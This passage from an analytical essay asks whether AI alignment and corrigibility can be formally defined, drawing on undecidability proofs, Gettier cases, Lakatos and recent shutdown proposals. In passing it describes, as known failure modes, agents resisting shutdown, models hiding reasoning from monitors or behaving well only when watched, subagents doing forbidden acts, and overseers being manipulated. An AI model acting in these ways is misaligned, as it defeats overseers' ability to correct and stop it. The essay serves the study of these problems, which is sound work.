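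Under a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, a fair process would settle which principles an AI should follow, so developers would not have to choose one set of values in advance. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one value system is correct, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but a fair process may be easier to define, since people who disagree about nearly every policy often accept the same rules for counting votes.

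Großmann concedes that developers can achieve narrow objectives, which limits the argument considerably. The paper's own example of an explicit target is an agent that may take only approved actions, and stopping on request is at least as easy to specify. Two overseers could still disagree about whether the agent should stop, but a designer can settle that by letting either of them stop it. So the argument supports the strongest reading of the claim that alignment resists formal definition only for alignment with human values in general, and only if the definition has to name one permanent target for everybody.

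The rest of Großmann's paper is about what happens after somebody has specified a target. It gives reasons to doubt that a system will meet its definition, but not to doubt that a definition exists. Training relies on a limited number of examples, and a model may follow its principles only when it expects someone to check. Monitors miss things, and models can learn to hide their reasoning from them. Rare failures also add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day.

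Großmann's claim that alignment does not compose bears more directly on definitions. In one experiment the paper describes, organizations of several AI agents, built from models trained to follow written ethical principles, achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on the ethical criteria. A definition that works for one agent may therefore fail for a group, much as two secure cryptographic components can be insecure when combined. Großmann grants that none of the studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The paper concludes that AI safety needs continuous monitoring and stronger institutions, but does not call for alignment research to stop.

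### Limits on checking

The arguments from computer science are the most rigorous of the four, and they have the least to do with definition. Like Nayebi's result about verifying corrigibility, they rest on the halting problem, which shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this to AI. For any program, there could be an AI that runs it and harms someone if and only if the program finishes. A perfect detector of harmful AI could therefore tell whether any program stops, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

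To get from here to the conclusion that nobody can usefully formalize alignment, three premises are necessary:

1. A sufficiently general AI system could behave like any program.
2. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is aligned.
3. If no algorithm can decide a property for every program, the property has no useful definition.

The difficulty for the argument is that Premise 2 is a theorem only once somebody has defined "aligned". Alfonseca and colleagues include the harmful act as a ready-made instruction and assume, as a best case, that people have already written perfectly reliable control rules in a programming language. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, assume a judge function that labels each output acceptable or unacceptable, and write that the main difficulty in practice is defining it. Yao (2025),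 in *The Alignment Trap*, assumes a function that scores the harm of each output and proves that checking a system against it is coNP-complete, so every known method may need a search that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. According to Großmann, Ayushi Agarwal has proved that checking any non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard even for simple neural networks, which has similar practical consequences.

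Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, separates definition from checking most clearly. Let $B(p,t)$ mean that program $p$ has performed a forbidden action within $t$ steps. Then

$$p \text{ is safe} \iff \forall t\; \neg B(p,t)$$

"The program never performs a forbidden action" is an exact definition of safety, but nobody can check it for every program. For example, a program might search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. That program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, is true. Running it would reveal a violation if one occurred, but could never prove that none will.

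Premise 3 is much too strong. Rice's theorem also applies to encryption programs, but cryptographers have useful definitions because they prove things about the schemes they design, not about every possible program. Melo and colleagues propose the same approach for AI. One of their designs runs the judge function on each output and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default, so the system is aligned by construction as long as it always stops. They published the paper under the more hopeful title *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

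Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this is not enough for a system that rewrites itself. A certificate for one version does not cover the next, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a modification will preserve safety. Designers could refuse any modification that lacks a safety proof, but the system would then have to forgo some harmless improvements. Gumbau Mezquita argues that every method of containment similarly reduces generality, speed or exactness.

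A checker can test a program limited to $T$ steps by running it for $T$ steps, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can be hardly any faster in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives within the limit is wrong. Checking every input is also impractical, because a 300-bit message, which is fewer than 40 characters, has $2^{300}$ possible versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

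Pérez-Acle also describes a way to defeat any set of rules for certifying safe programs. It uses a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rules never certify an unsafe program, they cannot certify this one, so it never performs the action and is therefore safe. But this is a safe program that fails the test, and the resistance reading requires an unsafe one that passes. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle also found that such obstacles come from adversarial programs and are not typical. This is only partly reassuring, because a capable AI might write adversarial programs.

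One argument in Yao's paper concerns definition. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for good behaviour. Yao argues that to make a learned system safe, they would need examples that mark the boundaries of every rule, and that they would need the full list of rules to produce those examples. However, people can reliably label pictures of cats without being able to define a cat, and models trained on those labels recognize cats they have never seen. Learning from examples therefore does not require a complete list of rules, though it gives no guarantee in situations unlike the examples. Yao also claims that the rules of safety contain more incompressible information than any feasible network could store. If true, this would support the strongest version of the view that alignment resists formal definition, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's description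 of safety as "a highly compressible concept".

These results show that people who build an AI system without planning for verification may be unable to verify it later, however good their definition of alignment is. A good definition could therefore come too late to be useful. That is close to the weakest version of the claim that alignment resists definition, but it does not show that alignment lacks a definition.

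### Is there a recipe for counterexamples?

A record of failures would be much stronger evidence of impossibility if someone had a general method for producing new failures. Philosophers do have such a method for definitions of knowledge. On the traditional definition, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases that meet all three conditions but do not seem to be knowledge. In one of them, Smith shows you a new Ford and a bill of sale. You infer that either Smith owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though you have no idea where Brown is. Smith was lying about the car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Your belief is justified, but it is true only by luck.

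The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) quotes a much older case, written around 770 by the Indian philosopher Dharmottara. Travellers see a mirage, take it for water, and find real water under a rock at the same spot. Philosophers responded to Gettier by proposing many repairs to the definition of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* groups them into attempts to require infallible evidence or to rule out luck, false evidence, evidence that further facts would undermine, and the wrong kind of causal link between fact and belief.

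Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, explained why such repairs keep failing. Suppose a definition says that knowledge is true belief plus some further ingredient, and that the ingredient makes truth likely but does not guarantee it. A counterexample then takes two steps:

1. Find a belief that has enough of the ingredient for knowledge but is false through bad luck.
2. Add some good luck that makes the belief true and leaves the ingredient unchanged.

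For example, Mary looks into the living room and believes that her husband is there, because she sees a man in his usual chair. Her eyesight is good, and she has never had reason to doubt such beliefs. This time the man is her husband's brother, whom she believes to be in Australia. But her husband is also in the room, on the other side, where she cannot see him. (Turri sets out another version of the recipe, in which the person deduces something true from a justified false belief, as in the case of the Ford.)

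A philosopher can avoid the recipe's counterexamples by requiring an ingredient that guarantees truth. But then people would know far less than we normally think they do, and the separate requirement of truth would be redundant. The recipe therefore works on every definition of the usual form, including ones nobody has proposed yet.

If alignment is meant to ensure that a system does no harm, the earlier point that somebody could object to any action gives a similar way to construct counterexamples to its definitions. For any criterion that does not refer to human values, and any system that meets it and does something, we can imagine a person for whom what the system does is worse than having no system at all. The system harms that person but still meets the criterion, because the criterion does not depend on who the person is. Nayebi's corrigible robot, which waits for approval and then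 does something its human will regret, is an example. A revised criterion can rule out these counterexamples only if it refers to human values or stops the system from doing anything.

This supports the value-dependence argument better than the list of failures does, but the person the recipe requires may be imaginary, such as someone who suffers terribly whenever a floor is clean. Designers have to protect real people, whose values overlap a great deal, so a criterion that includes a few facts about what nearly everyone wants might fail only for people who do not exist.

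A definition can escape Zagzebski's recipe for counterexamples if its criterion guarantees the intended property. Such a criterion would rule out most of what we count as knowledge, but in alignment it is what designers are looking for. Carey and Everitt's conditions escape the recipe by including the human's utility function, which someone then has to know.

Exceptions to a definition also depend less on luck in alignment. A Gettier case needs two coincidences, so the traditional definition of knowledge works well enough in ordinary life. A definition of alignment with equally rare exceptions could be dangerous, because no coincidence is needed if an agent searches for ways to meet a criterion without serving the criterion's purpose.

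The recipe does not apply when the intended property is control, because whether an agent stops when someone tells it to does not depend on whether that person is glad afterwards. Several tricks have worked against definitions of control more than once, such as having a subagent do what the agent may not, or influencing the person who gives the orders. These tricks are good places to look for the next counterexample, but later definitions explicitly cover subagents, and a trick that fails once a definition mentions it is not a recipe in Zagzebski's sense. To show that control resists definition, someone would need a method that still works against definitions written with that method in mind.

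## What are the arguments that the definitions are only immature?

People who think the definitions are only immature can point out that few researchers have worked on the problem, and that those researchers can explain many of the failures. Some repaired definitions also kept the guarantees of earlier versions, and a partial definition can be useful long before anyone has a complete one. Nobody has found a general way to break definitions of control, but that is no reason to expect one of them to work.

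### A small field

Max Harms, who researches corrigibility, told Wiblin in an interview that effectively nobody else was working on it full-time. A field this small can overlook simple alternatives. Researchers have usually tried to give an agent a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and make it corrigible as well. Harms considers this fragile because the useful goal gives the agent reasons to resist correction. He proposes training an agent whose only goal is corrigibility. If researchers have barely explored an alternative this basic, the definitions that have failed so far are only a small part of the possible ones.

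Harms called this alternative plan extremely dangerous in the same interview, and has reported that its formal version gives an agent an incentive to become incorrigible and take over the Earth. The new approach therefore produced another formal criterion that an agent could satisfy and still be unsafe, though this time the proposer found the problem.

More researchers might help. Woods and Ace hope that one of the field's new researchers is a year away from a crucial insight, but a commenter on their essay doubted that a field's progress depends on how many people work in it. A field can also be small because people tried the problem and gave up. Three of the 2015 corrigibility paper's four authors worked at an institute that now calls for a halt to AI development. If people leave because the problem looks too hard, the shortage is partly a result of the difficulty and cannot fully explain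 the failures. Having few researchers makes the failures weaker evidence that alignment cannot be defined, but it does not make success likely.

### How counterexamples improve a theorem

The philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos described how definitions improve through failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought that mathematicians usually start with a vague concept, a conjecture and a flawed proof, and that counterexamples help them refine all three.

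His main example is a formula about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then supposedly $V - E + F = 2$. This works for a cube but not for every solid:

| Solid | $V$ | $E$ | $F$ | $V - E + F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
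| Cube with a square hole drilled through it | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

(The front and back of the picture frame each have four faces, which meet at the corners. The front and back of the drilled cube are each a single ring-shaped face.)

Lakatos wrote his account as a classroom dialogue. When the hollow cube comes up, one student tells the teacher to surrender and scrap the formula. The teacher replies that a proof can be worth having even if it fails to prove what it set out to prove, since Columbus never reached India but did discover something interesting. The class then learns to treat counterexamples differently according to what they refute. The same approach works for the alignment record:

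| What the counterexample refutes | What to do about it | A case from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion, but none of the stated premises | Look for an unstated premise | Carey's robot with the sign error follows all three principles of assistance games and still ignores shutdown orders. The principles left out that its prior must be correct. |
| A premise, but not the conclusion | Find a weaker premise that will do | A robot can have good reason to defer to a human who sometimes makes mistakes, so deference does not require perfect rationality. |
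| Both | Make the premise a condition of the theorem | In Example 25 the agent's manipulation stops the human from asking for shutdown when it is needed. Carey and Everitt wrote vigilance into their definition. |

Adding conditions can exclude too much or leave a claim empty. Mathematicians could exclude the picture frame by restricting the formula to solids without tunnels, but this would also exclude the drilled cube, for which the formula holds. If they kept adding restrictions, they might be left saying only that the formula is true of every solid of which it is true. Alignment researchers run the same risk. An off-switch theorem that covers only robots with correct priors may cover no robot that anyone can build, and Carey and Everitt's algorithm uses their definition as its list of constraints. Their definition still has content, however, because they could prove things about it that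 it does not state, such as that the human never does worse than a neutral level on average.

Lakatos's account fits the alignment record quite well. But while a mathematician who excludes the picture frame from a theorem loses some generality, an AI developer whose theorem excludes manipulated overseers still has to deal with them once the system is in use.

### Productive mistakes

Adam Shimi, who worked on alignment at the company Conjecture, made a similar case for the whole field in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). Shimi would not bet on any alignment proposal then available but thought the field was advancing anyway, because scientists rarely solve a large problem in one step. For example, Copernicus's astronomy at first predicted observations less accurately than Ptolemy's. Shimi took the idea of a productive mistake from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied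 his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". The two men's conjecture later led to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

In another essay, Shimi compares alignment research to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Researchers cannot experiment on the disease, so they have to learn in other ways, and Shimi looks to theoretical computer science for examples. Complexity theorists spent decades trying to show whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They did not find the answer in that time, but they did prove that three kinds of argument could not settle the question by themselves, so anyone with a new proof can check whether it gets past these barriers. Designers can use the known counterexamples to alignment definitions in much the same way. Before developing a new shutdown proposal, they can ask what it does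 about subagents, about an agent that ties the button to a coin toss, and about a manipulated overseer. (Shimi's comparison with a future disease is less apt than it was, since experimenters can now test shutdown requests on working agents.)

A commenter on the 2022 essay pointed out that many great ideas looked like garbage at first, but so did a lot of actual garbage. The commenter's more serious objection was that many false starts in science led to the solution of some important problem, whereas alignment researchers need to solve one particular problem. Columbus's discovery, for example, didn't help anyone who needed a western sea route to India.

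It is also hard to tell which mistakes are productive while people are still making them. Shimi, for example, counted Alex Turner's theorems about power-seeking as promising work, doubting some of their assumptions but thinking that stating the idea formally had revealed its subtleties. Turner now regrets the thousands of hours that went into the theorems.

People can learn from a mistake only if somebody explains what went wrong. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that this often did not happen at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky linked to some corrigibility papers that he considered failures, but according to this critique, neither he nor the institute published a detailed account of why the approaches had failed, so nobody else could check their reasons. This criticism seems fair for work the institute kept private, but the published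 record is better. Taylor explained why causal indifference leads to bad bets, Armstrong explained why an agent can reduce an impact penalty by restricting its own future actions, and Carey and Everitt worked out the conditions under which several older proposals succeed. Explaining a failure afterwards is fairly easy, though, so we should have more confidence in an explanation if somebody uses it to make a new prediction that turns out to be right.

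### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos made successful prediction the test of good science. He thought people should judge a whole research programme, a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims, rather than each theory separately. When a prediction fails, scientists usually keep the core and change one of the other assumptions behind the prediction. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one.

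A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and at least some of these predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did. A degenerating programme makes no new predictions, or its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrially developed society, and after it happened in Russia, they came up with an explanation.

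An alignment criterion is a design, not a theory of nature, but people can still predict what will happen when someone builds it. Thornley predicted that agents trained only on the condition about trajectory lengths would also stop making sacrifices to influence their own shutdown, and the language models that Cullen and colleagues trained this way became much less likely to make them. This is a real but partial success by Lakatos's standard. Much of the work on indifference looks less progressive, because researchers made the changes to handle counterexamples they already knew about.

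Lakatos's test can also lead people to reject a programme too early. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that attempts to explain group differences in IQ by environment were a degenerating programme. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of large differences between generations of the same families, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme became the more successful one.

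The philosopher Paul Feyerabend turned this possibility into a dilemma. If scientists must abandon a degenerating programme, they will lose some that would have recovered, but if they may continue with it, the test does not help them decide what to do. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists or the people who fund them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never developed a full answer. The problem is worse for alignment, because somebody has to decide whether a definition is good enough to rely on, possibly before the programme has had time to recover.

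### What newer repairs keep

A repair to a definition is more convincing if it deals with a counterexample and keeps the previous version's guarantees. Several recent proposals build on older ones in this way.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) revives the compensating reward from utility indifference. The agent predicts how much future reward it would earn if it rejected a shutdown signal, and receives that amount whether it accepts or rejects the signal, plus a bonus for accepting. If the prediction is 10 and the bonus is 8, rejecting is worth 10 and accepting is worth 18. The bonus would normally give an agent a reason to seek shutdown, but this agent counts only the reward for its current step, so it gains nothing by arranging a signal for later. In one gridworld experiment, this agent was the only version tested that behaved as the designers wanted.

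Work on off-switch games also continues. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or check. If the game has a single step and the human always checks, it becomes the original off-switch game. However, the AI defers because it has learned that deferring earns it more reward, not because it is uncertain what the human wants, as in the original. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a penalty for asking and another for checking, so asking makes the result slightly worse whenever the human would have let the AI go ahead anyway.

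Separate lines of research also show signs of coming together. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game by attaching a shutdown instruction to every act the robot might perform. Nayebi combines the 2015 requirements, the off-switch game and attainable utility preservation in five objectives, and uses Carey and Everitt's theorem to show that people benefit. This is weaker convergence than in cryptography, where researchers proved two definitions of secure encryption equivalent, but it does show that alignment researchers are building on each other's results.

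A broader definition may have a much weaker guarantee, however. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* tries to cover the gradual loss of control that worried Christiano. It adds a meter that runs from 0, when people are fully in control, to 1, when they have lost control. If the agent breaks none of the safety rules, the chance that the meter rises above a level $\lambda$ within $T$ rounds is at most

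$$e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$$

For a level of 0.9, this limit is 96% after ten rounds and 99.6% after a hundred. The real risk could be far lower, but a theorem that allows a 96% chance of nearly complete loss of control offers very little protection. The definition now includes gradual loss of control, which is progress, but the theorem does not show that the agent avoids it.

### Partial definitions

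Developers do not need a complete definition of alignment to test whether an agent stops when its operator tells it to. Older shutdown tests use fixed scenarios, which can leak into training data. The method that Biyani and colleagues use can draw on fresh material, which helps with this problem. A test like this can reveal that a system is dangerous even if it cannot show that a system is safe.

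Partial definitions become more controversial when developers use them to design systems. Thorstad compares Thornley's agent to a person who reasons that they shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not the authorities jail them, they will be better off having kept the money. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, Thornley's agent does as well as it can for each possible length of its life but ignores that it could live longer and achieve more. Thorstad worries that developers might give up a lot of performance to prevent shutdown resistance that has simpler causes, such as unclear instructions.

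The comparison explains the lost performance well, but Thornley's design includes the tax-dodger's mistake deliberately, because an agent that considered how to extend its life would have a reason to resist shutdown. Whether the lost performance is worth accepting depends on how often agents would otherwise resist and how much damage they could do, and no definition can settle that. Developers might reasonably accept worse performance from an agent that runs a power station but not from one that sorts photographs.

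### Running out of time

Even if the definitions are improving, they may not improve fast enough. Shimi wrote in April 2022 that researchers might have 5 to 15 years, a range that begins in 2027, and did not know whether that would be enough. The scientific successes that people cite as encouragement often took much longer. Copernicus published his theory that the Earth moves around the Sun in 1543, but astronomers did not detect the slight yearly shift in the apparent positions of nearby stars that it predicts until 1838.

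One reply is that AI systems could speed up the research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith considers this an especially important use of AI and examines how it could go wrong. Some work on formal definitions seems well suited to automation. An AI could search for systems that meet a proposed criterion and still misbehave, or prove what a new criterion guarantees. If thousands of automated searches found only variations on known tricks, researchers would have much better evidence than they have now that the definitions were converging.

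The hardest part to automate is deciding what the criterion should capture. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it cannot check whether the theorem's model of a human is close enough to a real overseer. People would also need AI systems' help before knowing how far to trust them, and a misaligned system might recommend a criterion with a gap that only it had detected. Automation could therefore make the search for definitions much faster without reducing the time people need to judge them.

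### Why counting failures settles little

Both sides can explain a long list of failed definitions. Suppose that a hopeless field, in which no usable definition exists, would certainly produce a record like the present one, and that a young field with good prospects would produce it with probability 0.8. If someone starts with even odds, the probability that the field is hopeless becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.56$$

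The whole record has moved this person only from 50% to 56%.

Later failures add little evidence because the failures are not independent. After the first few, we already know that early definitions in this field tend to break, so another broken one is hardly surprising whether or not alignment can be defined. Researchers also look for counterexamples on purpose and publish the ones they find, so the number of failures partly reflects how hard they have looked. If the failures were independent, and a young field had a 0.8 chance of producing each of ten, it would produce all ten with a probability of only about 0.11, and the probability that alignment cannot be defined would rise to 90%.

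Other evidence could make a bigger difference. Suppose researchers repair a definition so that it excludes an old counterexample and keeps every earlier guarantee, and suppose such a repair is three times as likely in a young field as in a hopeless one. The repair would lower the probability that the field is hopeless from 56% to 29%. The factor of three is made up, and somebody could argue for a smaller one. But a single piece of evidence that is more likely under one view than the other can outweigh a long list of failures that are expected under both.

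### Better marks of progress

One sign to look for is therefore whether repairs keep the earlier guarantees. If each repair gives one up, researchers may only be exchanging one failure for another. A second sign is whether new counterexamples differ in kind from earlier ones. If the same trick keeps working, the repairs have probably missed its cause. A new kind of failure can teach researchers something, though new kinds should eventually become rare. A third sign is whether someone can apply the definition without already knowing what humans value. On the modest resistance reading, nobody will manage this for a definition that ensures benefit. Finally, developers' use of a definition would show that it describes something they can build or measure.

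| | Do repairs keep earlier guarantees? | Are new counterexamples new in kind? | Can people apply it without knowing human values? | Do builders use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Partly. Causal indifference stops the coin trick, but the agent gives up some normal work. | Partly. The coin trick revived an objection from 2010, but manipulation as a side effect was new. | Mostly, if they have a safe shutdown utility function | Only in research simulations |
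| Off-switch games | The original theorem survives as a special case, but deference often does not. | Yes. They include human error, wrong priors and private information. | No. The robot needs a good model of what people want. | Only in research simulations |
| Impact measures | Yes, until Armstrong's subagent. No later version handled both that case and the old ones. | Partly. Subagents were new here but already known from work on shutdown. | Partly. Somebody has to choose a suitable baseline and description of the world. | In research simulations, and later methods borrow parts |
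| Carey and Everitt's conditions | Yes. They exclude the main earlier counterexamples. | There are too few to judge. | Yes for obedience, no for vigilance and caution | Researchers test something close to obedience |
| Nayebi's ranked objectives | Partly. The agent waits for approval, but people benefit only if they are vigilant. | Mostly no. A human who approves everything is another inattentive overseer. | Mostly for the objectives, but not for the guarantee of benefit | No clear sign of it |
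| Thornley's condition on trajectory lengths | Partly. A neutral agent will not pay to influence shutdown, but it still makes some bad bets. | No. Subagents are a problem again. | Yes | Researchers have trained small language models on it |

The evidence on the first mark is the most encouraging. Carey and Everitt excluded the earlier counterexamples and proved a new guarantee, which would be surprising if every repair only moved the problem elsewhere. The evidence on the second mark is less favourable, because subagents were a problem in 2015 and still are for Thornley's agents.

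On the third mark, definitions that people can apply without knowing human values tend to allow manipulation. Thornley's condition does, while Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition prevents much of it but depends on human values. Researchers have not yet found a definition that does well at preventing manipulation and can be applied without knowing human values. Finding one would be strong evidence against the modest resistance reading.

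The fact that AI developers don't use these definitions is harder to interpret. One reader of Harms's work doubted that formal definitions matter much under current ways of building AI. If that is right, developers may have good reason to ignore them. But developers can also ignore a good definition. For example, cryptographers had defined security against chosen-ciphertext attacks about seven years before Bleichenbacher showed that web servers needed it.
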